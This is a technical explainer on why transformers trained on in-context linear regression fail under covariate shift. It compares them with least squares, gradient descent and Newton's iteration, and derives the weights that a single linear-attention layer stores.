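# How transformers trained on in-context linear regression fail under covariate shift

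## In-context linear regression and the algorithms transformers are compared with

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to perform a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. For example, a language model given a few French words with their English translations can translate the next French word. In-context linear regression is a version of this task that is simple enough to analyze with algebra. The input, or prompt, lists pairs (x, y) in which the number y is a linear function of x, and ends with an x whose y the network has to predict.

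In-context linear regression is an attractive task to study because it has good, long-established solutions. Statisticians have fitted lines by least squares for about two hundred years, and gradient descent on the same squared error produces successive approximations to that fit. Researchers can therefore compare the transformer's prediction with those of both algorithms on each prompt. On prompts like those in training, the predictions nearly agree, and several groups have taken this as a sign that the transformer runs one of these algorithms in its layers.

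Covariate shift gives a way to check which algorithm, if any, a trained transformer matches. It is a change between training and test in the distribution of the inputs x, while the rule linking x to y stays the same. For instance, the test inputs may be three times as large, or vary mostly along one direction. Least squares and gradient descent each make predictions on such prompts that can be calculated by hand, and these predictions differ even when the two algorithms look alike in training. A network that resembled one algorithm in training may match another under the shift, or none.

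### The training task

To build one training prompt, the experimenter draws a weight vector $w$ with $d$ entries, usually from the standard normal distribution $N(0, I_d)$. The experimenter then draws inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and a query input $x_q$ from a separate distribution, usually also $N(0, I_d)$, and computes the labels $y_i = w \cdot x_i$. The network receives $x_1, y_1, \dots, x_N, y_N, x_q$ and outputs a number $\hat y$, and its loss is $(\hat y - w \cdot x_q)^2$. An optimizer slightly adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average loss over a batch of prompts, then repeats this with a new batch built from new weight vectors.

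Each prompt has its own weight vector $w$, which never appears in the prompt. The network uses the same weights of its own for every prompt, and these stay fixed after training. Since no $w$ repeats, memorizing old ones helps little. The network lowers its loss by learning a procedure for making a prediction from the examples in the prompt.

The measure of success throughout is relative error,

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,(\hat y - w \cdot x_q)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,(w \cdot x_q)^2}.$$

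A network that always outputs zero gets a score of exactly 1, so a score above 1 is worse than ignoring the prompt. With standard normal inputs and weights, the denominator equals $d$.

A transformer turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, one per item, and passes the sequence through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part. Attention moves information between positions. For every position $j$, the layer multiplies the vector there by learned matrices to get a key $k_j$, a value $v_j$ and a query vector $q_j$ (not to be confused with the query input $x_q$). It takes the dot products of $q_j$ with the keys as scores, and adds the sum of the values, weighted by these scores, to the vector at position $j$. In a standard transformer, the softmax function first turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The MLP is a small network that works on each position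 separately, and layer normalization rescales the vectors to a standard size. The prediction is the dot product of a learned vector with the last layer's output at the query position.

Much of the theory deals with a stripped version, linear attention, which drops the softmax:

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P \sum_i v_i \,(k_i \cdot q_j).$$

Keys, values and queries are all linear in the prompt's entries, so the output of one layer is a cubic polynomial in those entries. If each vector $e_i$ holds a pair $(x_i, y_i)$, the sum can contain the terms $y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q)$. Running one step of gradient descent on the prompt and applying the result to $x_q$ produces exactly these terms. This match is the main basis for the idea that transformers learn in context by gradient descent.

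### The result that started the comparison

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues introduced the regression setting in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), where they trained a standard transformer on it from scratch. The model was from the GPT-2 family, with 12 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and 9.5 million parameters. Inputs had $d = 20$ dimensions, and prompts had up to about 40 examples. Training took 500,000 steps with 64 fresh prompts per step, or 32 million prompts. The loss covered every prefix of the prompt, so the model had to predict after one example, after two, and so on. Training began with easier prompts, which were shorter and used only 5 of the 20 input dimensions.

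The 12-layer model's relative error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares has zero error from the twentieth example on, because 20 noise-free equations determine 20 unknowns. With fewer examples, least squares can recover only the part of $w$ that the inputs span, so its expected relative error after $M$ examples is $1 - M/d$. The model's error stayed close to this value too. Cruder methods did far worse, including one that estimated $w$ as the average of the products $y_i x_i$, which is equivalent to one step of gradient descent from zero with a step size of 1.

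Memorization cannot explain the model's accuracy. If the model had stored all 32 million weight vectors from training and used the best one for each test prompt, its error would have been around 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained a model on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors. Using the best of these for each prompt would give an error of about 0.5, but the model did nearly as well as the original. They also found that the gradient of the output with respect to the query input points along $w$ when the prompt has at least 20 examples, and along the part of $w$ that can be recovered from the examples when there are fewer.

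The network was tiny even for its time, and the result is fairly narrow. It shows that a transformer can learn to compute an accurate linear fit on prompts from its training distribution. The fit is approximate, with an error of 0.0006 where least squares has none, and many procedures give answers close to the least squares answer. Garg and colleagues also tested prompts from other distributions, and the transformer stayed much more accurate under some changes than under others.

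### The candidate algorithms

Write the $M$ inputs of a test prompt as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the labels as a vector $y$. For a candidate weight vector $v$, the squared error on the prompt is $L(v) = \frac{1}{2M}\lVert y - Xv\rVert^2$. Two summaries of the prompt are enough for everything that follows:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{M} X^\top X, \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{M} X^\top y.$$

$S$ is the second-moment matrix. Each eigenvector of $S$ is a direction in input space, and its eigenvalue $\mu$ is the mean squared size of the inputs along that direction. Without noise, $b = Sw$.

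Least squares picks the $v$ that minimizes $L(v)$, or the shortest such $v$ if there are several. The solution is $v = S^{+} b$, where $S^{+}$ inverts the nonzero eigenvalues of $S$ and keeps the zero eigenvalues at zero.

Ridge regression adds a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v\rVert^2$ to the squared error, which pulls the estimate towards zero and gives $v = (S + \lambda I)^{-1} b$. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) credits Akyürek and colleagues with showing in 2022 that transformers can learn to implement this formula. Ridge regression is important when labels are noisy. Bai, Chen and colleagues recall in *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) that if the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ and $w$ comes from $N(0, I_d/d)$, ridge regression with $\lambda = d\sigma^2/M$ is the Bayes estimator, so no other method has a lower expected squared error.

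The value of $\lambda$ depends on the noise, the spread of $w$ and the number of examples, but not on the distribution of the inputs, so covariate shift does not change the best possible predictor. The same holds without noise, where $\lambda$ goes to zero and ridge regression becomes least squares. A network that had learned the optimal rule would need no retraining for larger or lopsided inputs. If a network's predictions deteriorate on such inputs, it has learned a rule that matches the optimal one on typical training prompts but differs from it elsewhere.

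Gradient descent starts from $v_0 = 0$ and repeats

$$v_{k+1} = v_k - \eta\,(S v_k - b).$$

The variants differ in how they set the step. Fixed-step gradient descent uses a single $\eta$, chosen in advance to suit the training distribution. Adaptive-step gradient descent computes $\eta$ from the inputs in the prompt, for example as $d$ divided by their mean squared length. Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a matrix $P$, the preconditioner, so the step size can differ by direction.

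Newton's iteration, the last candidate, approximates the inverse of $S$ without ever dividing. It starts from a multiple of $S$ and repeats

$$A_0 = \alpha S, \qquad A_{k+1} = 2A_k - A_k S A_k,$$

and its estimate after $k$ rounds is $v_k = A_k b$. It uses only matrix products and sums, which suits a transformer. It is also much faster than gradient descent. The number of gradient steps for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the condition number $\kappa$ of $S$, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue; the number of Newton rounds grows with the logarithm of $\kappa$.

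The algorithm a trained transformer resembles depends on its architecture. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on regression prompts with ten inputs of ten dimensions each, and its loss matched that of one step of gradient descent. Training had in effect chosen the single step size that gives the lowest average loss across prompts. They called such networks mesa-optimizers, meaning trained models that themselves run an optimization process.

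Deeper standard models seem to behave more like Newton's iteration than gradient descent. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used the 12-layer GPT-2-type set-up of Garg and colleagues and refitted the output step after every layer to get a prediction from each one. Between layers 3 and 9, each additional layer corresponded to about three more rounds of Newton's iteration, whereas the number of gradient descent steps needed to match a layer grew exponentially with depth. Fu and colleagues do not claim that the network runs Newton's iteration itself, since BFGS, another fast method that uses curvature, showed the same kind of match.

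Other researchers doubt that gradient descent is the right comparison even for small models. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a small linear-attention transformer that directly outputs the least squares fit for one-variable regression, and calls the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent "still unclear". In a follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), gradient descent needed four steps to match the closed-form solution, and the trained network seemed to have too few layers to perform that many. Most proofs concern linear attention, and *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) notes that nobody has established whether claims about algorithms in simplified models carry over to standard transformers trained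 end to end.

### Kinds of shift

Test prompts can differ from training prompts in several ways, and an experiment that changes two of them at once is hard to interpret. Covariate shift changes only the distribution of the inputs, in both the examples and the query. The labels are still $y = w \cdot x$, with $w$ drawn from its training distribution. In the simplest case, every input is multiplied by a scale $s$, which multiplies the covariance by $s^2$. Other cases stretch the inputs more in some directions than others, or confine them to a subspace.

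Scaling the inputs by a factor of $s$ while keeping the rule the same also scales the labels by $s$. A network might then fail because of the large labels, regardless of how it handles the inputs. A control experiment tests this by rescaling only $w$, which makes the labels $c$ times as large while leaving the inputs unchanged.

Every algorithm above computes a weight vector $v$ before it uses $x_q$, then outputs $v \cdot x_q$, so changing only the query leaves $v$ unchanged. Doubling the query doubles both the prediction and the true answer, and the relative error stays the same. If the query is perpendicular to all the example inputs, least squares, ridge regression, plain gradient descent and Newton's iteration all predict zero. Their relative error is then 1, which is the best possible with no information about the answer. A full transformer's output need not be linear in $x_q$, because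 the query input passes through the same softmax and normalization as the rest of the prompt.

Label noise replaces $y_i = w \cdot x_i$ with $y_i = w \cdot x_i + \varepsilon_i$. This changes the best prediction, so a method that is perfect on clean labels can do poorly on noisy ones even if it generalizes to new inputs. The last variable is prompt length, with $N$ examples in each training prompt and $M$ in each test prompt.

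### Multiplying every input by s

If the inputs $X$ are rescaled to $sX$, the labels become $sy$, so $S$ becomes $s^2 S$ and $b$ becomes $s^2 b$. For least squares the two factors cancel: $(s^2 S)^{+}\, s^2 b = S^{+} b$. The estimated weight vector does not change. The prediction for the rescaled query and the true answer are both multiplied by $s$, so the relative error stays the same. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) proves the matching fact for inputs with more dimensions than examples. It adds that label noise does less harm when the covariance grows by a factor of $s^2$ and the noise stays the same, because the variance that the noise causes in the estimate falls by a factor of $s^2$.

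Ridge regression with a fixed $\lambda$ changes a little when the inputs are scaled by $s$. Along a direction with eigenvalue $\mu$, it underestimates the weight by a fraction $\lambda/(s^2\mu + \lambda)$. This fraction falls as the inputs get larger and approaches 1 as they get smaller, so on clean labels the relative error can approach but not exceed 1.

For gradient descent, subtract each iterate from the true $w$. Since $b = Sw$, the update becomes $w - v_{k+1} = (I - \eta S)(w - v_k)$, and $K$ steps from $v_0 = 0$ leave

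$$w - v_K = (I - \eta S)^K\, w.$$

Along a direction with eigenvalue $\mu$, each step multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \eta\mu$. The error shrinks if $\eta\mu$ is between 0 and 2. Above 2, each step overshoots so far that the error grows, and it keeps growing without limit. Scaling the inputs by $s$ changes $\eta\mu$ to $\eta s^2\mu$, so a fixed step size fails once $\eta s^2$ times the largest eigenvalue of the original $S$ exceeds 2. Small inputs cause a milder problem, because $\eta s^2\mu$ is then close to zero and each step barely reduces the error.

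Newton's iteration has the same weakness in a sharper form. Each round squares the residual, $I - S A_{k+1} = (I - S A_k)^2$, which after $k$ rounds gives

$$w - v_k = (I - \alpha S^2)^{2^k}\, w.$$

*How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) states that convergence requires $\alpha$ to lie strictly between 0 and 2 divided by the square of the largest eigenvalue of $S$. Fu and colleagues list that upper limit as their starting constant, but at that value the residual along the direction of the largest eigenvalue is $-1$, which squares to 1 and stays there, so $\alpha$ should be smaller in practice. Rescaling the inputs by $s$ multiplies $\alpha S^2$ by $s^4$, whereas the corresponding factor for gradient descent is $s^2$.

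An example shows how abrupt the failure is. Let the original inputs have $S = I$, so the rescaled inputs have $S = s^2 I$, and set $\eta = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the best choices at $s = 1$. The relative error is $(1 - s^2)^{10}$ after $K = 5$ steps of gradient descent and $(1 - s^4)^{64}$ after five Newton rounds.

| Input scale s | Least squares | Gradient descent, η = 1 | Gradient descent, η = 1/s² | Newton's iteration, α = 1 |
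|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.056 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0 | 94 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 9.3 | 0 | about 10³⁹ |

Gradient descent becomes useless when the input scale $s$ reaches $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, and Newton's iteration does so at about 1.19. A step size of $1/s^2$ removes gradient descent's error altogether. This step size can be computed from the prompt, since the mean squared length of the inputs is $s^2 d$, and adapting it in this way makes gradient descent unaffected by scale.

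A real prompt with 40 random inputs in 20 dimensions does not have $S = I$. Random-matrix theory puts the eigenvalues of $S$ between roughly 0.09 and 2.9. The fixed step size that minimizes the error in the worst direction is then about 0.67. With that step size, the direction with the largest eigenvalue starts to diverge as soon as $s$ reaches about 1.015. Convergence is also slow, with about half of the weight along the direction with the smallest eigenvalue still missing after 12 steps. This helps to explain why a 12-layer model with an error of 0.0006 does not look like one plain gradient step per layer. Slightly exceeding the divergence limit does little damage over a few steps, so the error of a network of fixed depth should climb steeply with $s$ but remain finite.

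A smaller constant lets either algorithm tolerate larger inputs, but it slows gradient descent much more than Newton's iteration. To tolerate inputs three times as large, gradient descent must divide $\eta$ by 9 and take about nine times as many steps in its slow directions. Newton's iteration must divide $\alpha$ by 81, but each round roughly doubles a small starting value, so six or seven extra rounds make up for it. Training on a single input scale does not reward this extra tolerance, because the loss favours whichever constant works best at $s = 1$ with the available layers.

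The existence proofs have the same limits. Bai and colleagues prove that a transformer (with a ReLU function in place of the softmax) can approximate ridge regression to any accuracy, for prompts whose eigenvalues lie in a window fixed in advance. The number of layers grows in proportion to the condition number that the window allows. With $\lambda = 0$, widening the window to cover inputs three times larger and three times smaller would take roughly 81 times as many layers. Their theorem for gradient descent requires the largest eigenvalue to stay below $2/\eta$. Fu and colleagues prove that $k + 8$ layers can reproduce $k$ Newton rounds on any set of examples, with $\alpha$ fixed in the weights. The theorem guarantees that the transformer reproduces the Newton iterate, but that iterate is very inaccurate when the inputs are large enough. A transformer's ability to implement one of these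 algorithms is therefore not evidence that it will predict accurately at a new input scale.

### The algorithms under each kind of shift

An adaptive step size can easily handle a change in the scale of the inputs, but it can fail when their variance is uneven across directions. Suppose the step is $d$ divided by the mean squared length of the inputs, and half the variance in 20 dimensions lies along one direction. Then $\eta\mu = 10$ in that direction, and the iteration diverges even though the inputs have their usual average length. With a step of 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, the iteration always converges, but slowly in directions with little variance. A fixed preconditioner $P$ leaves an error of $(I - PS)^K w$. It can correct for the unevenness of the training covariance but not for that of any other covariance, and it does not protect against a change of scale.

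Rescaling the labels does not change the relative error of any of these methods. Each one computes its weight vector by multiplying $y$ by a matrix that depends only on the inputs, so labels $c$ times as large give predictions $c$ times as large. For the gradient methods, this requires starting at zero, because any other starting point would not scale with the labels. If a transformer's relative error rises when only the labels grow, no choice of step size or preconditioner can explain it.

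The formulas above average over the $M$ examples in the prompt. An attention layer without softmax may instead sum over them and multiply by a constant $1/N$ suited to the training length. A prompt longer than those in training then has the same effect as scaling the inputs by $s = \sqrt{M/N}$.

In the table, "same" means that the relative error does not change. The symbol $\mu_{\max}$ denotes the largest eigenvalue of the prompt's $S$. The second column uses its value before rescaling, and the third uses its value for $S$ as it stands.

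| Algorithm | All inputs × s | Inputs with another covariance | Labels × c, no noise | Noise on the labels | Longer prompt, M > N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Same | Exact once the inputs span every direction | Same | Fits the noise | Stays exact without noise; improves with it |
| Ridge regression, fixed λ | Rises for small s, never above 1 without noise | Shrinks weak directions more | Same | Optimal if λ matches the noise | Improves; the best λ falls as 1/M |
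| Fixed-step gradient descent | Diverges once ηs²μ_max > 2; slow for small s | Diverges if μ_max > 2/η; slow in weak directions | Same | Fits more of the noise with every step | Improves if it averages; if it sums, as inputs × √(M/N) |
| Adaptive-step gradient descent | Same | Safe if the step uses μ_max; may diverge if it uses average length | Same | As with a fixed step | Improves |
| Gradient descent with a fixed preconditioner P | Diverges once s² times the largest eigenvalue of PS exceeds 2 | Corrects only the training covariance | Same | As with a fixed step | As with a fixed step |
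| Newton's iteration, fixed α | Diverges once αs⁴μ_max² > 2 | Diverges if μ_max² > 2/α; copes well with weak directions | Same | Approaches the least squares fit, noise included | Improves if it averages; if it sums, as inputs × √(M/N) |

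## How one linear attention layer stores the training covariance in its weights

A single layer of linear attention is simple enough that its trained weights have an exact formula. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) derives it for training inputs drawn from $N(0, \Lambda)$, where $\Lambda$ is any fixed covariance matrix. The trained weights contain an approximate inverse of $\Lambda$. The layer applies this inverse to every prompt, so its predictions are good when the covariance of the prompt's inputs is close to $\Lambda$ and can be very poor otherwise.

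### From the prompt to a prediction

Zhang and colleagues write the prompt as a matrix with one column per example and a last column for the query:

$$E = \begin{pmatrix} x_1 & x_2 & \cdots & x_N & x_q \\ y_1 & y_2 & \cdots & y_N & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The zero fills the place of the unknown label. The layer then computes

$$f(E) = E + W^{PV} E \cdot \frac{E^\top W^{KQ} E}{N}.$$

Here $W^{KQ}$ is the product of the key and query matrices, and $W^{PV}$ is the product of the value matrix and an output matrix. The entries of $E^\top W^{KQ} E$ are the attention scores between pairs of columns. The prediction $\hat y$ is the bottom-right entry of $f(E)$, the position that held the zero in $E$. On a test prompt with $M$ examples, the layer divides by $M$ to average over the examples.

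Most of the output is irrelevant to the prediction, and so are many of the weights. Only the last row of $W^{PV}$ and the first $d$ columns of $W^{KQ}$ affect the bottom-right entry. With $d = 20$, that is 441 of the 882 weights. In the trained layer 40 of these are zero too, which leaves a single number $u$ in the corner of $W^{PV}$ and a $d \times d$ block $U$ of $W^{KQ}$. Multiplying out the formula then gives

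$$\hat y = x_q^\top A\, b, \qquad A = u\,U^\top, \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{M}\sum_i y_i x_i.$$

This is one step of preconditioned gradient descent from zero, with $A$ as the preconditioner. The step gives the weight vector $Ab$, and the layer takes the dot product of $Ab$ with the query.

### The matrix that training finds

The best $A$ follows from a short calculation. Without noise $b = Sw$, where $S$ is the second-moment matrix of the prompt, so the layer's weight vector is $ASw$. Averaging the squared error over $w$, the examples and the query gives

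$$\mathbb{E}(\hat y - w \cdot x_q)^2 = \operatorname{tr}\!\left[\Lambda\left(A\,\mathbb{E}[S^2]A^\top - A\Lambda - \Lambda A^\top + I\right)\right].$$

For normal inputs, $\mathbb{E}[S^2] = \Lambda\Gamma$, where

$$\Gamma = \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{N}\right)\Lambda + \tfrac{\operatorname{tr}\Lambda}{N}\, I,$$

and the error is smallest at $A = \Gamma^{-1}$. If every training prompt had $S = \Lambda$ exactly, the best choice would be $\Lambda^{-1}$. But $S$ varies from prompt to prompt, and a large $S$ makes the layer overshoot. The extra terms in $\Gamma$ make $A$ slightly smaller to limit this cost, and they disappear as $N$ grows.

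It is less obvious that training reaches this minimum. The loss depends on the product of $u$ and $U$, so it is not convex in the weights. If both are zero, for example, the gradient is zero as well, although the loss is far from its minimum. Zhang and colleagues prove convergence for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the population loss, which is the average over infinitely many prompts. They start from

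$$W^{PV} = \sigma\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{KQ} = \sigma\begin{pmatrix} \Theta\Theta^\top & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $\Theta$ can be almost any matrix, scaled so that $\Theta\Theta^\top$ has Frobenius norm 1, with $\Theta\Lambda \neq 0$. The scale $\sigma$ must be positive and small enough that $\sigma^2 \sqrt{d}$ times the largest eigenvalue of $\Gamma$ is below 2. Under these conditions the squared gradient always exceeds a fixed multiple of the remaining excess loss (a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality), so training cannot stall, and $uU$ converges to $\Gamma^{-1}$.

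Because of its initialization, the layer already computes a gradient step before training, with an arbitrary preconditioner. The zero blocks stay at zero throughout training, and the theorem shows that training corrects the preconditioner. It does not show that training would find the gradient step from ordinary random weights. Zhang and colleagues leave other initializations and finite step sizes for future work.

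Two papers from the same year support the result by studying the minimum of the loss without assuming a starting point for training. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, independently found that the same matrix gives a global minimum. They interpret the trace term as a regularizer that becomes stronger when prompts are short or inputs are large. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that every global minimum computes one gradient step when inputs and regression weights are standard normal. When the inputs have covariance $\Sigma$ and the regression weights are drawn from $N(0, \Sigma^{-1})$, the step is preconditioned by a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$. When they replaced the linear rule in training with a broad class of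 nonlinear ones, including random neural networks, the best layer for standard normal inputs still computed one plain gradient step on the linear regression loss, so the stored matrix depends mainly on the training inputs.

Infinite data and gradient flow both seem unnecessary. In *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023) trained $A$ directly by stochastic gradient descent, using one prompt from each of $T$ tasks. For inputs with covariance $I$, the excess error falls roughly as $d^2/T$ once $T$ is large. But training $A$ directly makes the problem convex, so their proof avoids the main difficulty in Zhang and colleagues' theorem.

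### Why the stored inverse works in training

The trained layer and least squares both start from $b$, and they differ only in the matrix that multiplies it:

$$\hat y_{\text{layer}} = x_q^\top\, \Gamma^{-1} b, \qquad \hat y_{\text{least squares}} = x_q^\top\, S^{+} b.$$

Least squares inverts the prompt's own second-moment matrix $S$, whereas the layer uses $\Gamma^{-1}$, which was fixed by training. On a long prompt from the training distribution, $S$ is close to $\Lambda$, and $\Gamma$ is also close to $\Lambda$ when $N$ is large. $\Gamma^{-1}S$ is then close to the identity, so the layer approximately recovers $w$. A plain gradient step with a step size of 1 would return $\Lambda w$ instead, which is wrong unless $\Lambda = I$.

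A small example shows the cancellation. Let $\Lambda = I$ in two dimensions, and take $N$ large enough that $\Gamma^{-1} = I$. The prompt has inputs $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, and the true weights are $w = (1, 1)$, so the labels are 2 and 0. These inputs have $S = I$ exactly, and $b = \frac12\left[2\,(1,1) + 0\,(-1,1)\right] = (1, 1)$. Both methods return the correct weights, although the layer does not invert a matrix.

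The layer matches least squares much less closely on short random prompts. For $\Lambda = I$ and $M = N$, its relative error is $(d+1)/(N+d+1)$, which is 0.34 for 40 examples in 20 dimensions. In the same setting, least squares has no error, and the 12-layer transformer of Garg and colleagues had an error of 0.0006. A single layer resembles least squares only when prompts have many more examples than dimensions, and even then a small error remains because $N$ is finite.

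### Larger and smaller inputs

Now multiply every input in a long test prompt by $s$. The matrix $S$ becomes close to $s^2\Lambda$, but $\Gamma^{-1}$ is still close to $\Lambda^{-1}$, so

$$\hat y \approx x_q^\top \Lambda^{-1}\left(s^2 \Lambda\right) w = s^2\,(w \cdot x_q).$$

If the test inputs are $s$ times as large as the training inputs, the prediction is $s^2$ times the right answer and the relative error is $(s^2 - 1)^2$. The error is 9 when the inputs are twice as large and 64 when they are three times as large. Shrinking the inputs makes the predictions too small, and the relative error approaches 1 as $s$ approaches 0.

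The next table compares this limit with a layer trained on $\Lambda = I$, where training and test prompts both have 40 examples in 20 dimensions. The layer's relative error is $1 + 0.656\,(s^4 - 2s^2)$, where $0.656$ is the factor by which $\Gamma^{-1}$ multiplies $b$.

| Input scale s | One layer, long prompts | One layer, 40 examples, d = 20 | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0 |
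| 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 0 |
| √2 ≈ 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 6.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 64 | 42 | 0 |

Short prompts make the error at large scales somewhat smaller, because the trace term in $\Gamma$ shrinks the layer's predictions. But when $M = N$, the layer becomes worse than always predicting zero once $s$ exceeds $\sqrt 2$, whatever the prompt length or $\Lambda$. Fixed-step gradient descent failed at the same scale in the earlier example, but the layer takes only one step, so its error grows only with the fourth power of $s$.

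No other choice of weights would avoid this failure. Scaling the inputs by $s$ also scales the labels by $s$, so every entry of $E$ is multiplied by $s$. The attention term is a product of three copies of $E$, and the added copy of $E$ contributes only the zero in its corner to the prediction. The prediction is therefore multiplied by $s^3$, while the right answer is multiplied by $s$. A layer that was exactly right at $s = 1$ must be wrong by a factor of $s^2$ at any other scale. Training on a range of covariances can change how the layer trades accuracy at one scale for accuracy at another, but one layer cannot be accurate at all of them.

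Mahankali and colleagues give a more general reason. The layer's weight vector is at most quadratic in the inputs, while ridge regression and least squares need a matrix inverse, a much more complex function of the inputs. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) relates the limit to depth. In its model, $L$ layers of linear attention produce a matrix polynomial of degree at most $L$ in $S$. One layer therefore gives a polynomial of degree at most one, which can equal $1/\mu$ at no more than two values of $\mu$.

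### Inputs that vary unevenly

Stretching some directions and shrinking others causes errors of both kinds at once. Suppose again that the layer was trained on long prompts with $\Lambda = I$, and that the test inputs have covariance $\operatorname{diag}(4, 1/4)$. On a long prompt, the layer's estimate of $w = (w_1, w_2)$ is $(4w_1, w_2/4)$. The first weight is four times too large and the second is four times too small. Weighting each error by the size of the query in that direction gives

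$$\text{relative error} = \frac{4\,(4-1)^2 + \frac14\left(\frac14 - 1\right)^2}{4 + \frac14} \approx 8.5.$$

Nearly all of this comes from the first direction, which has 94% of the variance.

Least squares recovers $w$ exactly here from two noise-free examples, as long as their inputs are not on the same line through the origin. Suppose the inputs are $(2, \frac12)$ and $(-2, \frac12)$, whose second-moment matrix is $\operatorname{diag}(4, 1/4)$. With $w = (1, 1)$, the labels are $2.5$ and $-1.5$, and $b = (4, \frac14)$. Least squares divides the entries of $b$ by $4$ and $\frac14$ and gets $(1, 1)$. The layer multiplies $b$ by the identity, which leaves $(4, \frac14)$. If the query repeats the first input, the layer predicts $8.125$, even though the correct label, $2.5$, is already in the prompt.

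Part of this error arises because the test inputs are larger on average than the training inputs. Rescaling them to match the training inputs' average squared length gives a covariance of about $\operatorname{diag}(1.88, 0.12)$ and reduces the relative error from 8.5 to 0.78. The remaining error comes from the unequal variance in the two directions, and no overall rescaling can remove it.

Shifting the mean of the inputs causes a similar error. If the test inputs have covariance $\Lambda$ and nonzero mean $m$, $S$ approaches $\Lambda + mm^\top$. For $\Lambda = I$ and an $m$ of length 2, the layer overestimates the component of $w$ along $m$ by a factor of 5, while least squares still recovers $w$ exactly.

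### Why new queries and unusual weights do less harm

The same formula explains why the layer tolerates some other shifts. Its weight vector, $\Gamma^{-1}Sw$, does not depend on the query. If the example inputs come from the training distribution and both $N$ and $M$ are large, this vector is close to $w$. Its dot product with almost any query is then close to the right answer, even if the query is ten times larger than usual or comes from a different distribution.

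This tolerance depends on having enough examples. Zhang and colleagues note that the prediction is zero when the query is perpendicular to every example input, which matches what Garg and colleagues observed in full transformers. The prediction is guaranteed to be zero only when $\Lambda$ is a multiple of the identity, since otherwise $\Gamma^{-1}$ can rotate $b$ out of the space that the examples span. The layer also does poorly in directions with little variance in training. If $\operatorname{tr}\Lambda = 20$ and $N = 40$, it recovers only 17% of the weight along a direction with variance 0.1, even from an infinitely long test prompt. Training queries are small in that direction, so the error has little effect until the test queries point along it.

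An unusual $w$ is also harmless, because $\Gamma^{-1}Sw \approx w$ holds for every $w$, whatever its length or direction. Label noise with mean zero averages out as the prompt gets longer. Even when the rule is not linear, the layer's regression weights approach $\Lambda^{-1}\mathbb{E}[yx]$, the best linear fit. For example, if $y = x^3$ and $x$ is standard normal, both the layer and least squares approach a slope of 3.

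These results assume that the training weight vectors varied in every direction. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) studies linear attention pretrained on a limited number of distinct weight vectors with a chosen covariance. According to its title, the match between training and test tasks determines how well the model generalizes. For a closely related layer, Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, find that the distribution of $w$ matters less as prompts get longer. Longer prompts don't reduce the effect of a change in the input covariance in this way, because they only bring $S$ closer to the new covariance, which $\Gamma^{-1}$ does not cancel.

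### A different algorithm from least squares

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the error on rescaled inputs that the trained layer does not implement least squares, even though its predictions may look similar in some settings. The known formula for the trained weights confirms this, because it has a fixed preconditioner where least squares has an inverse computed from the prompt. They draw the same conclusion about the full transformers of Garg and colleagues, which also failed on rescaled inputs, but there the errors were their only evidence.

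The failure is consistent with gradient descent, provided the step was fixed in advance. When von Oswald and colleagues tested their trained layer on data outside the training range, it still matched gradient descent, and both got worse quickly. Wu and colleagues call the layer's computation a "regularized Newton step", since Newton's method also multiplies the gradient by an inverse matrix. But the layer uses the inverse that suits the average training prompt, whereas Newton's method would use the inverse of the prompt's own $S$ and would therefore be unaffected by scale.

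### Single layers with softmax

Restoring the softmax does not by itself make the layer adapt to a new covariance. Suppose the inputs come from $N(0, \Sigma)$ and the scores are $x_i \cdot a$, where $a$ is the query multiplied by a stored matrix. Weighting the inputs by the exponential of these scores moves their mean from zero to $\Sigma a$. As the prompt gets longer, the softmax average of the labels therefore approaches $w \cdot \Sigma a$, the same limit as for linear attention. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) predicts this dependence on the input covariance for long contexts and tests it on an untrained attention head with random weights. When the scores are large, getting close to the limit can take a huge number of examples, so the two kinds of attention may differ considerably on short prompts.

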